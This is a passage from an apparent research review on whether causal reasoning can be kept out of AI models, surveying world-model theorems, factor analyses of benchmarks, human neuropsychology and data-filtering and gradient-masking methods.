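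The theorem also covers agents that cannot see the whole state of their environment. Cifuentes points out that it applies even to an agent that sees nothing useful, so this extension may bring the theorem less close to real conditions than it seems to. The goals depend on what happens in the environment, not on what the agent observes, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. Only the agent's opening choice requires knowledge. After that, it can wander at random until it has made enough attempts, and it may succeed without ever finding out. If the goals depended on the agent's observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about its environment.

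In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav prove that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts what it will observe. They assume that the environment can restart, so that an observer can recreate the same history and question the agent again.

Nayebi shows that the type of bet matters here too. An agent that always bets correctly on whether it will rain must know whether rain is more likely than not, but it needn't distinguish a 60% chance from a 90% one. To recover the agent's probability, an observer has to offer it many choices between betting on rain and entering a lottery, with different known odds each time. The agent also needs memory. If it can't distinguish two histories that call for opposite bets, and one bet is clearly better after each history, it must do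 badly after at least one of them.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are not told which environment they are in. This is more realistic than the announced shifts in the 2024 theorem. If two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does well in both must remember something that tells them apart. It may not have to remember much. A driver who has just arrived by ferry only needs to remember which country she is in to keep to the correct side of the road. To reconstruct the environment's dynamics from an agent's memory, Yamin and colleagues also have to assume that the memory is good enough to predict the results of goals that probe one step ahead.

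Hidden facts also make the counterfactual level harder to separate from the interventional one. An agent that cannot see everything has to infer hidden conditions from what has happened so far, which is very close to abduction, the first of Pearl's three steps. It also has to predict the results of different actions, which covers most of the other two steps. To answer counterfactual questions, it would mainly need a further assumption about how chance events would have turned out if it had acted differently.

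### World models in pieces

All these theorems assume an agent that is good at a wide range of things. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that this competence has limits for any imperfect agent that chooses its actions from the current state and the goal alone, without randomness or memory. For any failure rate below 100%, there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, at which such an agent fails more often.

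Intuitively, small shortcomings compound. An agent that does one thing 99% as well as possible, and must do it 460 times in a row, will succeed less than 1% as often as a perfect agent. This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which requires competence only up to a fixed depth. Language models aren't strictly in this class, because they can use the earlier conversation and usually choose their words with some randomness, but their abilities are typically uneven.

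Lu and colleagues therefore ask what an agent must know about one transition at a time. They give it goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. If its failure rate on those goals is below one half, its choices determine an estimate with

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

For P = 0.5, a failure rate of 1% and a goal depth of 101, the error is at most 0.008, compared with 0.07 under the general bound. Unlike in the general bound, part of the error depends only on the failure rate and doesn't shrink at greater depths. To certify a transition this way, the auditor must also already know its true probability or have a good estimate. The method can therefore check what the agent knows, but it can't be used to learn about an unfamiliar environment.

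The researchers demonstrated the method in a maze with 625 positions. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. The researchers had given the agent the incomplete model it planned with, so the experiment shows that an agent's behaviour can reveal where its knowledge is good, but it is not evidence that competence produced that knowledge.

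Developers could withhold some causal knowledge from an AI and still keep it useful. A robot could have an accurate model of doors and lifts, but no model of the alarm system, and still be excellent at deliveries. But the robot lacks only knowledge about particular actions, so this is closer to withholding facts about one subject than to withholding causal reasoning itself. It also works only if the useful tasks don't depend on the missing knowledge, and a robot that has to deliver parcels at night may need to know what sets off the alarm.

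Lu and colleagues also show why a developer can't confirm from bad performance alone that a piece of knowledge is missing, which was also true of the benchmarks. When an agent does badly at a set of goals, there is always some false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as good. The agent might have a false model, or it might have an accurate one and plan badly.

### From theorem to practice

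In these theorems, an agent "contains" a world model if an observer could calculate one from its choices, whether or not the agent plans with it. Chess programs use tables that list the best move for every position with only a few pieces left. A patient observer could use such a table to work out a good deal about how the pieces move. But the table can't reason about chess, and it would be useless if the rules changed. In principle, an agent could satisfy the 2025 theorem with an enormous table of this kind.

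In practice it would not fit in any computer. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals in the 2025 theorem grows doubly exponentially with depth, which means the exponent itself grows exponentially. Any real agent that handled most of these goals would need a compact way to generate its choices, and a model of the environment is the obvious one. This is a good reason to expect very general agents to use their world models, although nobody has proved that they do.

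Information that an agent can't use may still be dangerous, because other people can extract it. Someone could estimate how often a certain action succeeds by giving a competent agent a series of either-or goals and noting where its choice switches. The same procedure could help the agent's overseers. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting an agent's world model to check whether its plans are safe. Ceriscioli suggests finding out which parts of its environment an agent considers safe to manipulate, which might help limit power-seeking.

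The 2025 theorem also implies that withholding a world model from an agent would make it perform badly at some goal. If a developer made sure that nobody could use an agent's choices to estimate a certain 50% transition probability to within 0.25, there would have to be a goal of depth 101 or less at which the agent succeeds less than 8% as often as it could. But the theorem doesn't specify which goal, and it could be one with no practical use, such as "either the door opens at most 15 times in 50 attempts, or it opens more than 15 times". Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of tasks would also force an agent to learn a world model, but they have not identified a set that matches ordinary work. Nayebi argues more generally that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its tasks never test.

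It is also doubtful that today's language models meet the conditions. The 2025 theorem requires a finite list of states and probabilities that never change, and nobody can write such a list for a conversation or a company's finances. The models may also lack the required competence. Even the best one repaired fewer than half of the simulated systems in ACED, and very few of those with two independent causes. The 20-state experiment and Nayebi's theorem suggest that good average performance can be enough, but the models' averages on the harder systems are too low to imply much about what they have learned.

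The theorems rule out an agent that handles long, varied goals well, or adapts to every change of conditions without practice, yet encodes nothing about how its environment responds. The bound also tightens as the goals get longer. A developer therefore has more room to withhold interventional knowledge from a system that does short tasks in a fixed setting than from one meant to run long projects on its own. The theorems don't prove that current language models have causal models of the world. Evidence for that has to come from experiments on the language models themselves.

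## Is causal reasoning separable from general ability?

The theorems leave open whether a system that is good at most things could be bad at causal reasoning. Comparing existing models is a first check. If causal scores and other scores always rise and fall together across models, a developer has some reason to fear that she can't lower the causal scores without lowering the others.

### Tests that rise and fall together

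Psychologists study such patterns with factor analysis, which they developed for human intelligence tests. Suppose pupils take tests in algebra, geometry, spelling and reading. If pupils who do well on one test tend to do well on all of them, a single number for each pupil, called a factor, will predict most of the scores. The analysis also estimates each test's correlation with the factor, called the test's loading.

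If one factor explains everything two tests have in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings on that factor. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 correlate at 0.64, and the factor accounts for 64% of the variation in each. The other 36% is luck and whatever is specific to that test. A separate causal ability would have to show up in that 36%, or as a second factor shared by several causal tests.

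In factor analyses of language models, each model takes the place of a pupil. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, text prediction and reasoning. The reasoning factor correlated at 0.51 with comprehension but only 0.22 with text prediction. But the sample was small, and the three factors fitted the data poorly.

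Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. One general factor explained most of the variation in scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. They note that they had no spatial tests, which human test batteries include, so the similarity of their tests may have inflated the result.

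More recent studies that also find a dominant factor include Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh's *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (82% for all three) |
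| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variation that tests share |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because they depend on the method and on how similar the tests are. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis of a more varied set of benchmarks, puts the share at about half. The factor may also be weakening. On four tests, Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released since September 2024. The later group had only four models, so the drop could easily be chance.

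### One causal test among nineteen

Of these studies, only Kearns's has a separate score for causal reasoning. That study uses tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems on which earlier language models did worse than the average person. One task, "causal judgement", has 187 questions about short stories. In one story, a man tries to shoot his neighbour, his hand slips and the shot goes wild, but the bullet bounces off a boulder and hits the neighbour anyway. The model must say how a typical person would answer a question about what caused what.

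Scores on causal judgement are closely tied to scores on the other tasks, which predict them better than model size does. Kearns hid each task in turn and predicted its scores from the remaining 18. For the fifth of models that did best on causal judgement, these predictions had a mean squared error of 0.34, compared with 0.69 for predictions from model size alone.

Kearns argues that the general factor is a proxy for model size, but the results only partly support this. Removing the effect of size from every score lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. The single large factor split into three when Kearns allowed for lucky guesses and for scores levelling off near the top, but this happened whether or not the analysis included size. Causal judgement then grouped mainly with tasks such as detecting sarcasm. It could hardly have formed its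 own factor, since the analysis included no other causal test.

Correlations of this size still allow a model to do well on one test and poorly on another. If scores follow a bell curve and two tests correlate at 0.64, about 5% of the models that are two standard deviations above average on one test will be below average on the other. At a correlation of 0.48, the figure is 14%.

The causal judgement task measures agreement with popular opinion about causes and blame, not the ability to work out the effect of the hospital's drug. No published factor analysis seems to include CLadder or any other formal test of interventional and counterfactual reasoning. CLadder scores have risen steeply as models have improved in general, which is consistent with a close connection between causal reasoning and general ability. *CLEAR-3K* (2025), which tested whether 21 models could tell if one statement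 explains another, is evidence against a close connection. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even the larger models scored below 0.55, although they did better than smaller ones on other kinds of reasoning. As size increased, models went from rejecting too many explanations to accepting too many.

Models that do well on one causal test can do badly on another. In *ACED*, some models that were excellent at answering causal questions were among the worst at repairs. "Causal reasoning" may be several abilities, each tied to general ability to a different degree.

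### Why correlation does not settle it

A developer who wants to remove causal reasoning is asking an interventional question: how would removing it affect a model's general ability? Correlations between these abilities across existing models are associational evidence, and they can mislead when something else affects both abilities, as severity affected both treatment and recovery in the hospital example. If every pupil in a secondary school sat the same French and chemistry exams, the marks would be strongly correlated because older pupils have had more lessons in both, but cancelling chemistry would not harm anyone's French.

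Developers train nearly all language models on overlapping text and try to improve them on many benchmarks at once, so later and larger models tend to be better at everything. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median correlation is 0.68 even between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. But Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises these figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and the newer model would score higher on almost any test.

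Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Withholding causal reasoning would be hopeless in a deep world and fairly easy in a contingent one.

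Some evidence suggests that different abilities depend on separate work. Epoch AI found a second, much weaker pattern in which models that are good at acting as agents are relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models fit this pattern best, and Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between coding and science scores across 34 recent models, but a model's coding score predicted its science score only to within about 16 percentage points either way.

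Training choices can also push two abilities in opposite directions. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models and found that, after allowing for general ability, training associated with better instruction-following was also associated with worse reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries. The estimate for stories was much less stable than the one for instructions. Nobody in these studies had tried to produce a model that was good at everything except causal reasoning, so the lack of such models shows little about whether one is possible.

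A general factor can arise without a general ability. Krakauer mentions the psychologist Godfrey Thomson's 1916 explanation that each test draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests also use. Suppose there are 100 unrelated abilities and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5, which is roughly the correlation between people's scores on different tests. A developer who removed everything that one test depends on would also remove about half of what the other depends on. She could spare the second test by removing only the 25 or so abilities that it doesn't use, if she could find them. Removing an ability and measuring the damage elsewhere is therefore a much better test of separability than any correlation.

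Low correlations need the same caution. Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on a visual puzzle that involves completing a pattern of shapes had almost no correlation with general ability (0.09). But they tested only ten models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.7, which is too wide a range to show that the puzzle tests a separate kind of reasoning. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.06 between two tests of common sense and concludes that reasoning is not a single ability, but noisy scores or differences in question format could also produce a correlation that low.

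### Brain damage and regret

People are general reasoners too, and brain damage sometimes removes one ability but leaves others. These cases resemble an intervention more than comparisons between models do, because the damage changes part of a mind that used to work normally.

The best-known case is an experiment on regret, published in 2004, in which Camille and colleagues had people choose between two money wheels. Participants could then compare their winnings with what the other wheel would have paid. Healthy people felt regret when the other wheel would have paid more, and this influenced their choices. According to the review *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression*, patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, reported no regret, and what they could have won did not influence them.

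The task hardly requires counterfactual reasoning, because the second wheel shows what would have happened. These patients may have understood the comparison and not cared about it, so their results don't show that they had lost counterfactual reasoning.

The location of the damage is not entirely clear either. *Modulating OFC Activity With tDCS Alters Regret About Human Decision-Making* supports a role for the orbitofrontal cortex, since passing a weak current through the scalp above it changed how much regret volunteers felt. But *Cerebellar damage impairs the self-rating of regret feeling in a gambling task* reports that patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, were impaired in rating their own regret.

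Studies of what patients say are more informative about reasoning. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of brain-injury studies, describes a man with prefrontal damage who never spontaneously talked about what might have been, despite stressful events in his life. In a larger study, researchers asked patients with prefrontal damage to recall a bad experience and say what they now thought about it. The patients produced fewer counterfactual thoughts than healthy people. The difference disappeared when the researchers asked specific questions that guided people towards counterfactuals.

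So these patients still had the ability but seldom used it unprompted. Similarly, the language models that gave business advice usually mentioned causal problems only after a follow-up question. A developer who produced this behavior would be withholding causal reasoning only in the weaker sense.

Another review, *Counterfactual thinking in psychiatric and neurological diseases*, suggests that the damaged regions may not be essential for using counterfactuals to infer causes. It also suggests that patients who seldom think about what they could have done differently may learn less from their mistakes and may find it harder to work out what others think or expect.

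### Causes before counterfactuals

If children can reason about causes years before they can reason about counterfactuals, the first ability can exist without the second.

In a 1996 experiment, Paul Harris and his colleagues told three- and four-year-olds about a girl who dirtied a clean floor by walking across it in muddy shoes. Most children could say that the floor would have stayed clean if she had taken her shoes off. Eva Rafetseder, Josef Perner and their colleagues objected that a child can answer this correctly by using a general rule, that clean feet leave clean floors, and ignoring what actually happened. In their 2013 version, two children walk across the floor in muddy shoes. They asked what would have happened if one of the two had taken her shoes off. The floor would still be dirty because of the other child, but many of the children tested said it would be clean. Performance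 did not reach adult levels until about age 12.

Applying the rule about clean feet is interventional reasoning. The harder question also requires holding on to a fact about the particular case, as abduction does. Angela Nyhout and Patricia Ganea later found that four- and five-year-olds could solve a similar problem about a box that lights up when certain objects are placed on it. The children in the earlier studies may therefore have had trouble with the stories rather than with counterfactuals as such, which could explain the apparent gap of several years between Pearl's two upper levels.

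The two levels are also hard to separate in adults when they judge what caused a particular event. *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines* (Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a model of how people judge collisions between balls. In the model, someone who sees ball A knock ball B through a gate imagines the same scene without A. The more certain she is that B would have missed the gate, the more readily she calls A the cause. If that is right, a person without counterfactual reasoning could know that muddy shoes dirty floors but would struggle to say whose shoes dirtied a particular floor.

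### From brains to networks

Brain injuries can be selective because different regions do somewhat different work. A neural network may not have such regions. In the network that learned the map of Manhattan, for example, the codes for different intersections overlapped, so damage to one would probably affect others. But researchers can edit a network far more precisely than a stroke or tumour damages a brain, and they can test thousands of copies. So even if researchers found no clean separation in people, networks might still have one.

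The human evidence also concerns the wrong level of causal reasoning for most safety purposes. The patients lost regret or the habit of imagining alternatives, and the young children struggled with questions about what would have happened. The bluff in the war game depended on predicting the effects of one's own actions, and none of this evidence shows a person who lacks that ability but reasons well in general.

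## Where does the skill come from in training, and could data choices keep it out?

A developer who doubts that she can remove causal reasoning from a finished model might instead try data filtering, which means removing chosen material from the training data so that the model never learns the skill. To know what to remove, she has to know where the skill comes from.

### Experiments in the text

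Much of a language model's training text describes people intervening, such as in experiments, repairs or cooking mistakes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper.

They tested how much a network can learn from such records. They built small systems of five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to push a chosen variable as high as possible. A network learned to copy the expert's moves from recordings, without acting itself. In the recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the hardest test it was the strongest influence on E. Now free to act, the network ran the experiments, found the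 new link and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of four simpler strategies, two of which relied on correlations.

So the network had learned how to find causes as well as a set of causes. In a larger version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network experimented correctly on combinations it had never seen. For this to work, it had to act on a new system, not just watch it.

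Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. It played a text game in which an object's colour, shape or texture determines whether it wins, and the player can alter objects to find out which feature matters. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered. Chinchilla could then solve games in which the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar features, so this result shows what the model could do with a very good prompt.

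Explanations can make up for missing experiments. In another test, every winning object in the training data was unusual in colour, shape and texture at once, so the data could not show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape chose by shape when different objects were unusual in different features. A developer who deleted all reports of experiments to keep the skill out would therefore have to delete the explanations too.

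### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, deny that language models reason causally. They conjecture that a model learns correlations between statements of causal facts in its training text, as it learns any other correlation in language, and repeats those facts when asked. Their tests suggested that the models of the time were poor even at repeating causal facts.

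If they were right, withholding the skill would be much easier, because a developer who deleted the causal statements from the training data would leave the model with nothing to recite. They are probably right about some answers. For example, a model can say whether smoking causes cancer by reciting its training data, without working anything out.

But recitation can't explain how Lampinen and colleagues' network used a link from D to E that appeared nowhere in its training data. They present this as a reply to an earlier version of the parrot argument, which held that we shouldn't expect language models to generalise about causes. The reply is incomplete because their network was not a language model. Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a network on text, which makes it a closer match, and it answered counterfactual questions about causal models for which it had seen no counterfactuals. Recitation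 also can't easily explain GPT-5.5's high score on the CLadder questions that contradict common sense, although shortcuts may account for part of it.

### Procedures come from many documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents behind particular answers. They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents. For each document, they estimated how much the probability of an answer would have changed if the document had been left out of training. (This is a counterfactual question about the model. Answering it exactly would mean retraining the model once per document, so they used a mathematical approximation.)

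Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. A document containing the answer was among the 500 most influential for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero. The most influential documents for those questions tended to show how to do the same kind of calculation with other numbers. Text or code demonstrating the slope formula was among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

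Individual documents also mattered less for reasoning than for facts. A developer might be able to remove a fact by finding the few documents that state it, but removing a procedure would require finding everything that demonstrates it, much of which is in code. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, were ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the training data generally. They were also over-represented among the documents that made the answers less likely, so more code does not necessarily mean better reasoning.

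The study covers three kinds of mathematics and no causal reasoning. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with other slope questions, but mostly not with other kinds of problem, so a model may learn many separate procedures instead of one general skill. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample could have missed rare but very influential documents. They think this is unlikely because the sample contained answers to many of the reasoning steps, and those answers had little influence.

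*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that language models learn better from ordinary text, code and mathematics if they first train on abstract, structured data with no meaning. A filter for causal language would find nothing to delete in such data.

### Learning counterfactuals from rewards

Pretraining is only the first stage. Vashishtha and colleagues took small open models from the Qwen family and trained them further on counterfactual questions about programs with a hidden random number. In one version, the models imitated worked solutions written by a stronger model. In the other, they learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward only when the final answer was exactly right. All the training programs used simple "if … else" branches. Here is how often the 7-billion-parameter model then gave exactly the right answer:

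| Test programs | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 14% | 59% | 68% |
| Longer branches | 28% | 42% | 58% |
| Several hidden numbers | 18% | 23% | 36% |
| Loops | 3% | 2% | 8% |

Imitation helped most with programs like those in training. Reinforcement learning carried over better to new kinds of programs, and also to word problems, such as one about the cost of an office party with an undisclosed service fee, which imitation didn't help with. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning found that those trained by reinforcement learning were the most likely to go through abduction, action and prediction in order, and that many of their remaining errors were calculation mistakes. On harder problems, the models trained by imitation tended to guess the hidden number or get lost in needless special cases.

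A developer who filtered every causal sentence out of pretraining could therefore bring the skill back later by training with a reward that isn't explicitly about causes. The experiment used counterfactual questions, so it doesn't prove that ordinary programming practice would have the same effect. But debugging involves similar reasoning. A programmer sees a wrong output, infers what hidden state produced it, and works out what the program would have done with a different line of code.

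*Physics of Language Models* (2026) is slightly more encouraging for the developer. It reports that practitioners find it hard to teach a model new reasoning skills after pretraining, and it recommends mixing examples of reasoning into the data from early on. A developer who wanted a weaker reasoner could keep those examples out of the early data. However, the paper also reports that when developers save most explicit reasoning data for later stages, the simplest two-step reasoning still begins to emerge in models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of pretraining. That scale is small by current standards, so leaving out the examples seems only to delay this skill.

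### Filtering out a subject

Filtering works well for some kinds of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, and a small classifier then judged whether each flagged document was about the forbidden topics. This used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data.

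The filtered models did no better than chance on biothreat questions when they had to assess each possible answer separately, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the filtered topics. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Those safeguards also wore off after fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text, which did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

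The attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run it could run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues think a shortage of good training material might be a greater obstacle than computing power, since the collection of biology papers they used is part of a set of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. An article about a medieval siege might contain only two sentences on treating typhus, but a document filter must keep or remove the whole article. The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained a small network to label each token as medical or not. In the most effective version, they replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder.

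After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering was equivalent to training with about a thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored around chance on questions from two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning after filtering as after a leading method of unlearning, which is meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model.

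These results depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford added errors to a good classifier's labels, even a few made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting far more text, but this makes the model worse at everything else unless the developer also scales up training. Models can also learn from small fragments of text. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some French from short phrases quoted in English documents.

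### Confining a subject to part of the network

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that a filter either lets some dangerous text through or removes useful text too. For example, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the biothreat documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues propose selective gradient masking instead, which keeps the dangerous text in the training data and controls where the network stores what it learns from that text.

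They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, about 3% of the main components in one experiment. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

- When the text is clearly about the unwanted subject, only the reserved part changes.
- When the text is clearly about something else, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
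- When the label is uncertain, the whole network learns as usual.

At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero, which removes the knowledge stored there. The method tolerates labelling errors because the reserved part soon specialises in the unwanted subject. When the model later trains on an unlabelled passage about that subject, most of the resulting changes still happen in the reserved part.

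Shilov and colleagues used this to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. For any given level of general knowledge, the model lost more biology than it did with filtering. Reaching the same general knowledge took about 6% more computing power than ordinary training. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, compared with 13 million after unlearning. A strict filter did equally well on this measure, but it also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. These models were very small. In even smaller ones, with 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as size increased, which is encouraging if the trend continues.

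### A filter for causes

None of these experiments tried to filter out a form of reasoning. To see what that would involve, take three short passages.

A recipe might read, "Mix the flour and water and rest the dough for an hour. If it is still stiff, add a spoonful of water. Bake until the crust is brown. Opening the oven early makes the loaf sink."

A user might write in a bug report, "The app crashes whenever I upload a photo. I turned off the wifi and it still crashed. I went back to version 4.1 and the upload worked. A smaller photo would probably have gone through."

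A history paragraph might read, "The river flooded in March, and the mill closed for six weeks. Bread prices doubled because the bakers had no flour. Crowds broke into two bakeries. If the council had repaired the dam the previous autumn, the town would still have had bread."

A cautious filter might delete only sentences about what would have happened. A broader one could also delete stated causes, marked by words such as "because" and "makes". The broadest would delete any sentence that pairs an action or event with its result. This is how many of the four sentences in each passage they would remove:

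| What the filter deletes | Recipe | Bug report | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of what would have happened | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Those, and stated causes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Those, and actions or events paired with results | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The first two filters miss the middle of the bug report, which is the most instructive part. The user changed one thing and the crash remained, then changed another and it stopped. These two experiments suggest that the new version is at fault and the wifi isn't, but neither sentence contains a causal word. A model could learn a good deal about interventions from millions of reports like this one, even if a developer had deleted every "because" and "would have" from its training data.

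The third filter removes the experiments, but it also removes everything else except "Mix the flour and water and rest the dough for an hour" and "Crowds broke into two bakeries." A model trained on what remained would learn very little about baking, software or history. These passages mention causes unusually often, so we can't assume the filter would remove ten of every twelve sentences from ordinary text. But it would do the most damage to instructions, repairs and explanations, which are what people want help with.

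Deleting single tokens wouldn't keep the skill out, because the causal information lies in the pairing of an action with its result. No word in "I went back to version 4.1 and the upload worked" is causal by itself, whereas "catheter" is a medical word wherever it appears. A developer could hide just the results, so that the model was never trained to predict what an action leads to, but she would need a classifier good enough at causal reasoning to recognise an action and its result in any subject.

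Programs are another source of the skill. The line "if x is above 15, return x + r" defines a small causal model, even though it describes no events, and anyone who runs it with different inputs is intervening on that model. To remove this source, the developer would have to remove code from the training data, and with it the ability to program, which is one of the most valuable things models do.

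Selective gradient masking copes better with bad labels, but it needs plenty of text that is clearly free of the unwanted subject. The rest of the network trains on that text while the reserved part is switched off. If the text includes recipes, and predicting the next line of a recipe involves working out what heat does to dough, the rest of the network will learn to work that out. Zeroing the reserved part after training would then remove very little of the skill.

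Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Causal reasoning is broad, but it isn't a domain of knowledge in this sense. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. This would explain why it worked for biological threats, when other researchers' attempts to filter out toxic text had sometimes left models easier to manipulate. Being rude requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up almost anywhere. Causal reasoning is similar in this respect, so by this test it is a poor candidate for filtering.

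### What the rest of the data teaches

Even a perfect filter would not remove what a model can work out from the remaining text. Marosi and Antal (2026) measured this with chess in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. A player in check must deal with the threat at once, which makes most moves illegal. They trained networks on transcripts of games without any checks, then showed them positions from other games where a player was in check. These networks ranked the move actually played first among the legal replies 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for networks trained on every kind of position.

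The filtered data had failed to teach the rule that a player must answer check. In a related experiment, a network was given games containing checks but was not trained on the replies to them. It put about half its probability on moves that did not answer the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained network. So it had learned a lot from other positions about which replies were good, but not that it had to answer the check.

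Marosi and Antal also varied how much of the training on checks they withheld. If a network keeps a fraction f of it, then at a given level of general progress

odds(f) = f × odds(all) + (1 − f) × odds(none),

where the odds are those of choosing a legal reply in a particular position, and "all" and "none" refer to networks that kept all of this training or none of it. Suppose a fully trained network has odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, and one without this training has even odds. Keeping a tenth then gives 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.8 to 1, which is 64%. Deleting the last tenth would only bring it down to 50%, because the rest of the data supplies that much. The formula was accurate for chess and for a language model's knowledge of capital cities, but other skills fitted only after adjustments.

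When the researchers restored the missing training, the chess networks learned the skill with less than 1% of the data that a new network needed, or 3% to 7.5% counting the steps needed to restart training smoothly. To check that earlier chess training was the reason, the researchers also taught the networks an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty, made by scrambling the names of the moves. Learning the arbitrary rule took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as learning the real one.

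As networks became generally better, withholding data left a wider gap, but closing it took less data. This helps explain the very large slowdowns that Rathi and Radford found. A large model trained without medical text falls far behind one trained with it, but needs less of that text to catch up than a weaker model would. Marosi and Antal found the same pattern when they withheld most text about the programming language Rust from a 7-billion-parameter model, and concluded that filtering delays a capability.

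The delay would probably be short for causal reasoning, since so much other text depends on it. A narrow piece of the skill might stay missing for longer. Marosi and Antal taught a chess network to answer checks by knights, which a player cannot block. The share of its replies to other knight checks that were legal rose from 57% to 90%, but its score fell slightly where blocking was the only legal reply. Abduction may be such a piece, since nobody has shown that a network would learn it without worked examples.

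### Putting it back through the prompt

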